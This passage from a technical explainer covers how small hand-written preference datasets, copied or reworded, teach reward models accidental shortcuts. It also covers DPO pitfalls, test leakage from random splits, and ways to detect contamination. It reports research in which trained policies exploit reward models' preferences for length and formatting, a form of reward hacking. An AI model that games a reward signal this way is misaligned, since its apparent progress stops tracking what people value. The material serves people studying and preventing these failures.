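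When each prompt has two answers, near-copies affect scores through the weights that all the prompts share. Suppose the short answer is preferred in seven of the ten seeds and the thorough answer in the other three, and the reward model has a single weight for length. With 100 rows per seed, the short answer is preferred in 700 rows and the thorough one in 300. Now suppose a filter rejects most rewordings of the short answers because they change the meaning, leaving 40 rows for each of those seven seeds. The thorough answer is then preferred in 300 rows and the short one in only 280, even though the short answer was preferred in seven of the ten original judgments. A large model could also distinguish the seeds by subject, but on a new subject the shared preference for length may decide the score.

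Many variants change only the prompt. Voting theory's independence of clones does not protect against these, because it covers redundant candidates, not redundant votes. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats prompts as votes when people use them to rank language models, and considers it insufficient to protect against redundancy only among candidates or only among votes. Similarly, 100 rewordings of the question about France in a hand-made file act as 100 votes for naming the capital.

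The earlier correction for copies, dividing each row's loss by the number of rows from its seed, also works for variants and doesn't require computing embeddings or distances. It corrects for unequal numbers of variants per seed, but not for seeds that resemble each other. If four of the ten seeds ask for a capital city, answers that name the capital still get four tenths of the weight. The author has to decide whether that is too much, based on the questions the finished model will have to answer.

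## How accidental features of the seed pairs become the reward

In the egg pair and the pair about the capital of France, the chosen answers are specific and the rejected ones are vague, as the author intended. But both rejected answers also contain "it is", and neither chosen answer does. A reward model that learned to give "it is" a low score would rank both pairs correctly, and its training loss would look the same as if it had learned to recognize vagueness.

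### How many features separate ten pairs by chance

Suppose a feature has nothing to do with quality, and in every pair exactly one of the two answers has it. Which answer that is amounts to a coin toss. In n independent pairs, the chosen answer has the feature every time with probability 1/2^n, and the rejected answer has it every time with the same probability. In both cases the feature separates chosen from rejected answers perfectly. With p such features, the expected number of perfect separators is

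2p / 2^n

| Independent seeds | Expected perfect separators among 10,000 irrelevant features |
|---|---|
| 5 | 625 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 |

With ten seed pairs, about 195 more features fit nine of the ten on average. These averages hold even if the features are related, although related features tend to either all separate the pairs or all fail to.

Ten thousand features is a modest number for text, because any comparison between two answers counts as a feature, such as which has more commas, which has the longer average word, or which uses "the" more often. The hidden state of LLaMA 7B alone provides 4,096 comparisons, one for each number in it. If the sign of each difference were random, about eight of these numbers would be either always higher or always lower in the preferred answer across all ten pairs.

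The formula applies only to features that differ between the two answers in every pair. Length nearly always does, but a particular phrase usually doesn't, because most pairs contain it in neither answer. If each answer independently had a 50% chance of having each feature, the expected number of features out of 10,000 that perfectly separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones would be only 0.02. Rare features can still do some harm. A phrase that distinguishes the answers in only three of the ten pairs has a one-in-four chance of being always in the preferred answer or always in the rejected one, and the model can then use it to predict the preferred answer in those three.

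Copying changes none of these features, so the 20 that separate chosen from rejected answers in the ten seeds also do so in all 1,000 rows. A coincidence in ten pairs then looks like a rule confirmed by a thousand. With 1,000 independent pairs, even the most lopsided of 10,000 chance features would match only about 56% of the labels. Variants remove only the coincidences they happen to change. Of the four variants of the France pair shown earlier, only the paraphrase removes "it is" from the rejected answer, while the new country, the opening phrase and the typos leave it in.

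### How training divides the credit

Suppose all weights in a linear head start at 0, the intended feature is higher by 1 in the chosen answer of every pair, and the 20 accidental separators also differ by 1 in every pair, each always in the same direction. The gradient is then the same size for all 21 features, so their weights stay equal in size throughout training, and the intended feature contributes one twenty-first of the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers in every pair.

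On a new pair, the intended feature still favors the better answer, but each accidental feature now favors either answer at random. If w is the common weight, the score gap is

w · (1 + S)

where S is the sum of 20 terms that are each +1 or −1. The model orders the new pair correctly when S is 0 or more, which happens 59% of the time. It therefore gets every training row right and does little better than guessing on new questions. The real figure would be lower still, because the remaining 9,980 features also receive some weight. More copies only raise w, as the growth of the score gap implies, which makes the model more confident without making it right more often.

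### Habits of the author and the template

Other features separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones because of the author's habits. Someone who writes a good and a bad answer to the same question will often make the good one longer, more polite and more careful, and the bad one curt or absurd. If the author makes the chosen answer longer nine times out of ten, length has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of separating ten pairs perfectly, compared with 0.2% for a feature that varies at random. Each additional independent seed pair halves the number of features that separate the pairs by chance, but if the same author wrote a hundred more pairs, the chosen answer would still be longer in about ninety of them.

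If every rejected answer is ridiculous, a reward model can learn to recognize ridiculous answers without learning what makes one sensible answer better than another. Modern language models rarely write ridiculous answers, so when the reward model compares two sensible ones, its scores depend on whatever other features it picked up from the training pairs.

A template can make an accidental feature predict the label perfectly. In the fallback data of *Lab Specification*, all rejected answers begin with the same remark about an interesting question, so the first few words reveal the label in every row. A language model that rewords the seeds also adds its own style. That style predicts the label if the model polishes only the chosen answers, but much less so if it rewords both answers, since both then share much of the style.

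RLCD, one of the datasets in *A Long Way to Go*, resembles hand-written contrasts. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, and its instructions for the rejected one asked for something worse, such as an unhelpful reply. Always picking the longer answer finds the chosen one in 63.1% of RLCD pairs, compared with 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, which people judged, and 59.6% of Stack pairs, which are labeled by users' votes on answers to technical questions.

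The researchers then removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length difference. In the reward models trained on WebGPT and Stack, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 and 0.55, respectively, to slightly below zero. In the model trained on RLCD, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Perhaps the opposite instructions also produced differences in tone or detail that correlate with length, and equalizing length didn't remove them.

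### Format and style in larger datasets

Reward models trained on large public datasets pick up similar shortcuts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model write two versions of an answer that differed mainly in that feature. Three people and four reward models judged each pair. The reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public collection of preference data.

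The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of the pairs. On average, the amount of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%. It was only about 15% for structure, where the models preferred the list-like version 89.5% of the time and people mostly did too.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for these features in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer used jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time, a small imbalance compared with the models' strong preference for jargon. For structured answers, the figure was 65.5%. These figures suggest that training amplified a slight tendency in the data, but the models may also have acquired part of the preference in pretraining.

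Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested the effect of training data. They started with up to 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with real prompts and labels from GPT-4, and removed every pair that contained the format under study, either bold text or lists. They then added a small number of artificial pairs. In each, the two answers had the same content, but only the one marked as chosen used the format. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on this data for one epoch and tested it on 200 new pairs whose answers differed only in the format. An unbiased model would prefer the formatted answer about half the time.

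| Artificial pairs added | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The smallest addition, at most about 100 pairs, raised the preference for lists by 20 points. One seed produces that many rows in the running example. The artificial pairs probably had such a large effect because the two answers in each pair differed only in format, so all of the gradient came from format. The other pairs contained no lists, so they could not correct the association. A program that adds an opening phrase to the chosen answers and leaves the rejected ones unchanged would create similar conditions.

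Reducing one bias can also strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model before and after other researchers retrained it to remove several known biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

All this evidence comes from thousands of varied pairs, so we can only infer that it applies to ten hand-written seeds. The bias could be stronger in the small dataset, because an author's habit may hold in all ten pairs, whereas the strongest imbalance Bharadwaj and colleagues found was 65.5%. It could also be weaker, because 1,000 rows provide only about 56 training steps, which may be too few to change a large model much. Zhang and colleagues' artificial pairs also came from many different prompts, while 100 copies of a seed show a shortcut in only one setting.

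### When a pretrained model favors the intended feature

The calculation with 21 equal features leaves out what the model knew before it read any preference pairs. A pretrained language model may represent the difference between a specific and a vague answer much more strongly than the presence of "it is". Suppose the intended feature differs by a in every pair, while the accidental ones still differ by 1. Its weight then grows a times as fast, and in the score that weight multiplies a difference that is also a times as large. The score gap on a new pair becomes

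w · (a² + S)

With a = 3, the model orders 98% of new pairs correctly instead of 59%, if we again ignore the weaker features. With a = 5, the intended feature outweighs all 20 accidental ones even when they point the other way. So a strong pretrained model could learn the intended feature from ten pairs. But the model would favor any prominent feature in the same way, and length or politeness may be as prominent in the hidden states as helpfulness.

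*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the optimistic view. The researchers compared two versions of a reward model with 435 million parameters, one trained on three general datasets and the other also on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons about helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 marked each text for 19 features. Two, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets the dataset was meant to teach, and the other 17 were "spoilers" such as eloquence and a positive tone. A regression estimated how much each feature added to the reward model's score with the others held constant.

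Training on HH-RLHF changed the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to +2.09 points and reduced the effect of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. This moved the model toward the target and away from a shortcut, but it was still sensitive to style. When Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new error were 13% higher when rewording made the chosen answer less positive, and 12% higher when it made the rejected answer more positive. Paraphrased variants are therefore risky, because a change of tone that a person would overlook can change the ranking.

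Oprea and Bâra (2026) used the same dataset in *Preference learning in shades of gray* and reported that features such as length had only weak effects on their own, though combinations of them mattered. This suggests that one surface feature need not dominate in a large and varied dataset.

The Stack experiment in *A Long Way to Go* suggests that a reward model can learn the intended feature instead of an accidental one if the intended feature is also easy to learn. After balancing, length no longer predicted the label, but the reward model still ordered 61.9% of held-out pairs correctly, so it must have learned something else. On WebGPT, balancing reduced accuracy to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. The paper suggests that Stack may contain other features that are easy to learn.

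They also tracked the model's confidence in individual training pairs over several epochs, and for most pairs it stayed near zero. The model was confidently right mostly on pairs where the longer answer was preferred, and confidently wrong mostly on pairs where the shorter one was. A shortcut such as length therefore does the most damage when the quality people care about is hard to recognize.

The reward model is therefore most likely to learn the intended feature if the pretrained model already represents it clearly and some pairs contradict the shortcut. HH-RLHF probably had many harmless answers that were not eloquent and many eloquent ones that were not harmless, so a reward model could learn to tell the two qualities apart. Ten pairs by one author may include no such contradictions. Copying the pairs can't add any, and rewording them does so only by luck. None of these studies tested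 how far pretraining can make up for missing contradictions in a dataset of ten seeds.

### Over-optimization

A reward model with a mild bias can still rank ordinary answers fairly well. The bias becomes a problem when a policy is trained against the model, because training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest. Lambert calls it over-optimization when the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure begins to fall. He distinguishes this from overfitting because the training signal is itself an imperfect substitute for the real goal, and the policy has been optimized too far against it. He relates it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

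Suppose a reward model trained on short answers learned that longer is better, and now scores an answer by its word count L. Suppose also that readers value detail only up to a point, so an answer's true value is L − L²/200.

| Words in the answer | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 14.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 300 | 300 | −150 |

The chosen answer about eggs has 16 words. Around that length, longer answers have both a higher reward and a higher true value, so no comparison between short answers would reveal that the reward also favors answers that are too long. Training the policy on this reward first improves its answers and then makes them too long, while the reward keeps rising.

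In 2023, *A Long Way to Go* showed how much of the apparent progress could come from longer answers. The researchers trained policies with 7 billion parameters using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. On WebGPT questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers into brackets of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each bracket. This rise was only 2% of the total gain in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack, where answers were already near the maximum length and couldn't grow much.

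They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The length formula gives its highest reward when an answer has exactly the target length, which ranged from 120 to 250 tokens depending on the dataset. Language models judging in place of humans preferred answers from the model trained on this formula to those of the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the learned reward. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may have favored longer answers themselves, but that can't fully explain the results, since the formula's answers on WebGPT averaged only 118 tokens. The experiment shows, at least, that a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons could be hardly more useful than a crude rule about length.

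Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to test whether the format biases they studied carry over to policies. They had an 8-billion-parameter model write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on these pairs with DPO. All the resulting policies used bold text and lists more often than the starting model, even the one whose reward model had seen no artificial pairs.

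The effect was stronger when the policy kept writing new answers during training and the reward model kept scoring them. After the first of three such rounds, with 20,000 prompts, a policy was about as biased as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single pass, and further rounds increased the bias. PPO also scores new answers during training, and it too produced more bias than the single pass. The researchers point out that a policy can add a list more easily than it can improve an answer's content.

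#### Repeated rounds with new judgments

A common remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and start again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four such rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and smaller reward models, with 70 or 160 million parameters, were trained on its labels for 1,000 prompts per round. The researchers could always check the large model's score, so they knew when a policy's real quality had started to fall.

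In the first round, quality collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained whatever the researchers tried. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds together worked best. Starting each round from the original policy also helped, because a policy that had badly exploited an earlier reward model was hard to repair.

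The improvement depends on the new judgments. Once the policy starts to exploit a preference for long answers, the next round compares long answers with each other, and some of the longest lose. A project that returns to its ten seeds in every round has no comparison that could show that the policy has taken a preference too far, however many new variants it makes. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from the pooled comparisons in their simulation, allowing the same prompt to appear several times worked nearly as well as not allowing it, but each repetition brought new answers and a new label.

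### What happens under DPO

Training with DPO does not avoid the accidental features, because they remain in the data. The policy learns directly from the pairs, making answers with the features of the chosen answers more probable relative to those with the features of the rejected ones. Lambert notes that direct methods like DPO are also prone to over-optimization.

#### Labels that never disagree

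All copies of a seed pair have the same answer marked as chosen, so nothing in the data limits the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains that at DPO's optimum, the probability of the rejected answer divided by that of the chosen one is then 0, however large β, the setting meant to keep the policy near its starting point. In ordinary RLHF, a separate reward model offers some protection because its score gap usually stays finite. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the loss of this protection as one reason DPO can produce a policy that always gives the same answer.

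Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed a different loss, called identity preference optimization (IPO), to prevent this. Let h be the logarithm of how much training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one. The IPO loss for a pair is

(h − 1/(2β))²

This loss has its minimum at a finite value of h, which is 5 when β = 0.1. At that point the odds have grown by a factor of about 150, and if h goes higher, the loss rises again. A hundred copies of a pair have the same target as one copy, so they can bring the policy to that point sooner but not push it past. The loss limits only how strong the learned preference becomes, though, and a policy trained with it can still learn to avoid "it is".

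#### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, not on either probability alone. If the starting model gives each answer a probability of 10%, the two results in the table have the same loss.

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other answers | Odds of chosen against rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 80% | 1 |
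| Result 1 | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% | 100 |
| Result 2 | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% | 100 |

In the second result, the policy hardly ever gives the answer that the author preferred. *C2-DPO* (2025) calls the problem underspecified because a policy can reach the lowest loss even if it gives both the chosen and rejected answers a probability of almost 0. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that training can reduce the loss by driving the rejected answer's probability toward zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer's. The logarithm makes this easier because a small absolute change in an already small probability greatly changes the ratio.

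Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* for a fall in the chosen answer's probability. To test whether it occurs only with complicated data, they trained three models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to as low as 3%. Much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "Yes", which does little harm. But when they trained a smaller model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability.

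When a pair prefers "No" to "Never", DPO pushes the model along the difference between the two words. Both words express disagreement, so that shared meaning largely cancels out, and the direction from "Never" to "No" may not represent disagreement at all. Other words that happen to lie in the same direction can then become more likely.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyzes a simplified policy that gives each word a weight and ignores word order. Suppose the chosen answer is "leave it for six minutes" and the rejected one is "leave it for sixty minutes". The shared words cancel out, so training raises the weight of "six", lowers that of "sixty" and leaves the other weights unchanged. Eventually, the most probable five-word answer is "six six six six six", and the probability of the chosen answer approaches zero. A real language model takes account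 of word order and would not normally go this far, but training pushes it in the same way toward whatever distinguishes the two answers.

DPO can also move probability from nearly all answers to the one that was already most likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes this as a squeezing effect. For a hand-written pair, the most likely answer may well be neither of the two, since a person wrote both.

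#### Which pairs are risky

Pal and colleagues, who introduced a variant of the method called DPO-Positive in 2024, suspected pairs whose answers differ in only a few words. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different degrees of similarity. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement. A measure based on hidden states did. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden states over all positions in the chosen answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Their score is

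H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. The chosen answers' probabilities fell more in groups with higher scores, in exactly the predicted order.

Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers that the models had written themselves. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so the label only ranked one refusal above another. DPO lowered the Llama model's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to make it refuse. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, adjusted for length, prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Adding a term to the loss that directly favors the chosen answer, as DPO-Positive and several other methods do, also prevented the fall but raised refusals less.

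Hand-written pairs are probably safer in one respect than pairs in which a program makes one answer from the other by a small substitution, because a human author usually makes the two answers very different. A longer chosen answer, as in the egg pair, also tends to lower the similarity score. In the DeepLearning.AI lesson, by contrast, the two columns differ only in whether they say "Qwen" or "Deep Qwen". The number of edits is a poor guide to the risk, so anyone using such rows should record the log-probability of the chosen answers during training instead of relying on the loss or the score gap.

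Large numbers of related rows can make the problem worse. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen answer and of answers with similar meanings. With many pairs, the effects of one pair extended to related answers in other pairs and interfered with them, which may be another cause of displacement. Razin and colleagues also show in their analysis that a chosen answer loses probability if it appears as the rejected answer to another prompt.

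A template can easily produce this conflict. If the author fills the rejected column with other countries' capitals, "The capital is Rome." can be the chosen answer for Italy and a rejected answer for France. The model can tell the rows apart by their prompts, but training on each row about France still makes that sentence less likely, while the rows about Italy are meant to make it more likely.

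## Why accuracy measured on such data is misleading

The pseudocode that built the 1,000 rows shuffles them, trains on 900 and reports accuracy on the other 100. The rows come from only ten seed pairs, so nearly every test row has copies or variants in the training set, a fault known as leakage. The test therefore mostly measures whether the model remembers pairs it trained on, and accuracy will usually be close to 100% even if the model can't rank the answers to any new question.

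### What a random split does

Call two rows siblings if they come from the same seed. When 10% of the rows go into the test set at random, each sibling of a test row has about a 10% chance of landing there too. If a test row has k siblings, the probability that at least one of them is in the training set is about

1 − 0.1^k

A test row with only two siblings already has a 99% chance of having at least one of them in the training set. In the running example, each test row has 99 siblings, and on average about 89 of them are in the training set. A test row would have no siblings there only if the whole test set came from a single seed, which is too improbable to ever happen.

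A program that learns nothing about answer quality can score well on test rows made from the same ten seed pairs. It stores the seeds, finds the one most similar to each test row and picks the answer closer to that seed's chosen answer. It scores 100% on exact copies and gets most variants right, because a typo or an added opening phrase leaves most of the words unchanged. On a question that no seed resembles, such as one about South Africa's president, it can only guess.

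Wrong labels go unnoticed when the test rows are variations of the same hand-written pairs as the training rows. If whoever wrote the pairs marked the wrong answer in two of ten, about 20 of 100 test rows repeat the mistake, and matching those labels counts as correct. A model that reproduces every label scores 100% on the test but about 80% against the right labels.

The loss on held-out rows is no better as a warning. Developers often stop training when this loss starts to rise, but on copies it equals the training loss and keeps falling. Take a pair with a score gap of 4.57, at which the model is 99% confident. Its loss is 0.010 on training and test copies alike. Now suppose a second person judges the same pair and agrees with the author with probability 0.73, the agreement rate among InstructGPT's labelers. The expected loss on the new judgment is

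0.73 × 0.010 + 0.27 × 4.58 = 1.24

A model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of only 0.693.

### Splitting by seed

The remedy is to split by seed, so that all rows from one seed fall on the same side. The simplest way is to divide the seeds before making any variants:

```
shuffle(seeds)
train_rows = make_rows(seeds[1 to 8])      # 800 rows
test_rows  = make_rows(seeds[9 to 10])     # 200 rows
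```

No test row now shares a seed with a training row, but the test set contains only two distinct questions. With exact copies, the model gets all 100 rows of a seed right or all of them wrong, so accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100%. A model that guesses on each seed reaches 100% a quarter of the time. With variants, accuracy can fall between these values, at 81% for example, but it then measures only how consistently the model handles rewordings of the same two questions.

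A confidence interval makes the problem visible. If a model gets all n independent test pairs right, the 95% interval extends down to the accuracy p at which such a perfect result would still occur 2.5% of the time:

p^n = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/n)

For two pairs, p is 16%. Counting all 200 rows as independent would give 98% to 100%.

| Independent test pairs | Interval if all are correct | Interval if 80% are correct |
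|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16–100% | – |
| 10 | 69–100% | 44–97% |
| 50 | 93–100% | 66–90% |
| 200 | 98–100% | 74–85% |

An author with ten seeds can use all of them for testing by training ten models, each on nine seeds, and testing each model on the seed it has not seen. Ten correct results out of ten would be fairly good evidence, since guessing would achieve this only once in 1,024 attempts on average. A confidence interval calculated from these results is only approximate, because the ten models share most of their training data.

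Splitting by seed works only to the extent that the seeds are unrelated. If four of the ten seeds ask for a capital city, two randomly chosen test seeds will include at least one of those four in two-thirds of splits, and at least two of the four will always be in the training set. Treating all four as one seed would be safer. The author's habits are harder to separate, because the chosen answers are longer in both the training and test seeds. In the fallback data of *Lab Specification*, where every rejected answer opens with the same remark, accuracy would be close to 100% no matter which prompts were held out.

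Held-out questions of the same kind can overstate progress in large models too. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems, into two halves of 125. They trained Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on altered versions of the first half, with worked solutions. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, but stayed at about 28% on True Detective, a related benchmark. This is weak evidence that the gain didn't transfer, since guessing gives about 24% on True Detective and its problems may have been too hard for the model. Still, testing only on the second half of MuSR would have shown a gain of about 20 points without showing how narrow it was.

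### Overlap in published preference data

Careful researchers also find the same prompts on both sides of a split. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, worked with 148,211 pairs from public preference datasets and reserved 24,806 of them for a final confirmation test. To find repeated prompts, they first normalized the text in four steps:

- convert equivalent Unicode characters to a common form, so that a full-width "A" becomes an ordinary one;
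- change all letters to lower case;
- replace each run of spaces or line breaks with a single space;
- remove spaces at the beginning and end.

They then removed every confirmation pair whose prompt also occurred in another split. Of these pairs, 121 matched the training set, 904 the validation set and 1,252 the ordinary test set. Some matched more than one split, so the total removed was 2,245, or 9%. One likely reason for the overlap is that the data included two versions of UltraFeedback.

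The 121 pairs that matched training prompts were only 0.5% of the confirmation set, so leaving them in could have changed the measured accuracy by about half a percentage point at most. The other matches matter because a confirmation test should be independent of data the researchers have already used to check their models. The 22,561 remaining pairs still shared 12,554 prompts, so Lin and colleagues averaged the results within each prompt before averaging across prompts.

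#### Benchmarks for reward models

Testing on a public benchmark may not avoid the problem, even though its questions come from elsewhere, because many benchmarks reuse prompts that also appear in training data. *RewardBench* (2024), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, warned that some models might have trained directly on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench, two older test sets.

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs used to train the highest-ranked model on RewardBench. The benchmark's maintainers told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in one part of the collection might overlap with the test. A language model, Llama 3.1 405B, had written that part, including the prompts. The maintainers suspected that it had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and was reproducing them. If so, synthetic data can contain test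 questions even when nobody copies them on purpose.

The maintainers' script looks for sequences of 7 to 13 words that a training prompt shares with a RewardBench prompt. Liu and colleagues ran it on their own data and on two other widely used datasets:

| Dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
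| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, after removal | 460 | 445 |

The researchers removed the flagged pairs from the affected part of the data and retrained their models. The average score rose from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion-parameter model and from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The scores should have fallen if the overlap had inflated the earlier ones. The researchers suspect that many of the removed pairs contained preferences that differ from those in RewardBench.

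Overlapping prompts don't always raise a score. The script compared only prompts, and a training pair with the same prompt but different answers doesn't reveal which of the benchmark's answers is marked as better. The leak in the running example is much more direct, because a test copy shares its prompt, both answers and its label with rows in the training set.

*RewardBench 2* was designed to make such overlap less likely. About 70% of its prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, and its makers checked all of them against twenty common benchmarks. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original; the larger Skywork model, for example, fell from 93.8 to 75.8.

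Much of that drop comes from the format. On the new benchmark, the model must pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A model that gets 93.8% of pairwise comparisons right, with independent errors, would rank the right answer above all three wrong ones only 83% of the time (0.938³). The rest of the drop could come from harder questions. The version trained after the removal scored 75.3 on the new benchmark, almost the same as the original model, which again suggests that the overlap had done little to raise the Skywork scores.

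### What near-duplicate detection finds

A search for near-duplicates is necessary when the file doesn't record which seed each row came from, or when the test comes from outside.

Exact matching after normalization finds very few of the variants. Of the four variants of the France pair shown earlier, only the one with the added opening phrase keeps the original prompt. The typos, the paraphrase and the new country all change the prompt, so it counts as new.

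#### Shared word sequences

A common method is to search for n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes searching all the training data for eight-token sequences. No dataset had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents.

These figures may be low partly because the method misses some copies. The twelve-word egg question contains five eight-word sequences, all of which include "egg", so a single typo in that word removes every match. The question "What is the capital of France?" has only six words, too few for even one such sequence, so even an exact copy would go undetected. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) points out that a threshold of eight is impractical for texts this short.

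A lower threshold for overlap in wording finds more duplicates, but it also flags different questions that share common phrases. For example, it would match "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Italy?" *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a compromise that requires both an overlap in wording and a shared specific detail, such as a name or a quoted title. This rule would keep the question about Italy, because the countries differ. Together with exact matching, it removed 27 of 12,999 training prompts.

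Searches for shared word sequences (n-grams) miss almost all paraphrases. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model reword questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When they compared 100 rewordings with their originals, a search for shared ten-word sequences detected none of them. When they trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded questions and answer options, its score on the original test rose from 54.8 to 85.9.

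#### Embeddings and language-model judges

Embeddings can find paraphrases, but Yang and colleagues found that no single similarity threshold worked for all subjects. A cosine of 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions, while 0.8 missed rewordings in sociology. They therefore used embeddings only to find the most similar candidates and had GPT-4 decide whether each one was really the same question. On reworded English questions in three subjects, this achieved F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.97. (The F1 score combines the share of duplicates found with the share of flags that are correct, and its maximum is 1.)

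Spiesberger and colleagues used the same two steps to search Olmo 3's training data, including its preference pairs for DPO, for disguised versions of programming problems. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates on its own. Even among candidates with a cosine similarity above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were true duplicates, so similarity alone would have flagged many texts that were not duplicates.

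Some developers now combine all these methods. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a benchmark question and a training text go to a language-model judge if their embedding similarity reaches 0.75 or if at least half of the question's word sequences also occur in the training text. The judge then rates how serious the overlap is.

What should count as a duplicate depends on what the test is meant to measure, so no threshold can decide whether, for example, the questions about France and Italy are duplicates. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) argues that texts with similar meanings are often legitimate training material, and that embedding searches make it harder to separate memorization from useful learning.

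### Tests that such a model tends to fail

The basic test is to measure accuracy on new prompts, preferably written by someone who hasn't read the seed pairs and doesn't share their author's habits. Testers can also look for why a model fails by rewording the inputs and by writing pairs in which a shortcut feature favors the worse answer.

Wu and colleagues' reWordBench applies 28 changes, including both kinds, to RewardBench pairs. The table gives accuracy before and after each change for two reward models trained on large preference datasets, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model and InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter model.

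| Change to the test pairs | Skywork 8B | InternLM2 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase prompt and answers | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% |
| Replace a letter in 30% of words | 91% → 85% | 88% → 78% |
| Exchange the formats of two mathematical answers | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% |
| Add "# bad" to every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% |
| Add "# bad" to the better program and "# good" to the worse | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% |

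The third row concerns a flaw in RewardBench. In all its mathematics pairs, the final answer is in a box in the correct solution and under a heading in the wrong one. When Wu and colleagues swapped these formats, the Skywork model lost 22 points, so it had apparently been getting some pairs right because of the box. InternLM2 lost nothing, which shows that a model can do well on these pairs without relying on the format.

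The comments in the last two rows have no effect on what the programs do. Adding "# bad" to both programs hardly changed accuracy, so unfamiliar text alone can't explain the collapse in the last row. The models were relying on the words "good" and "bad" instead of the code.

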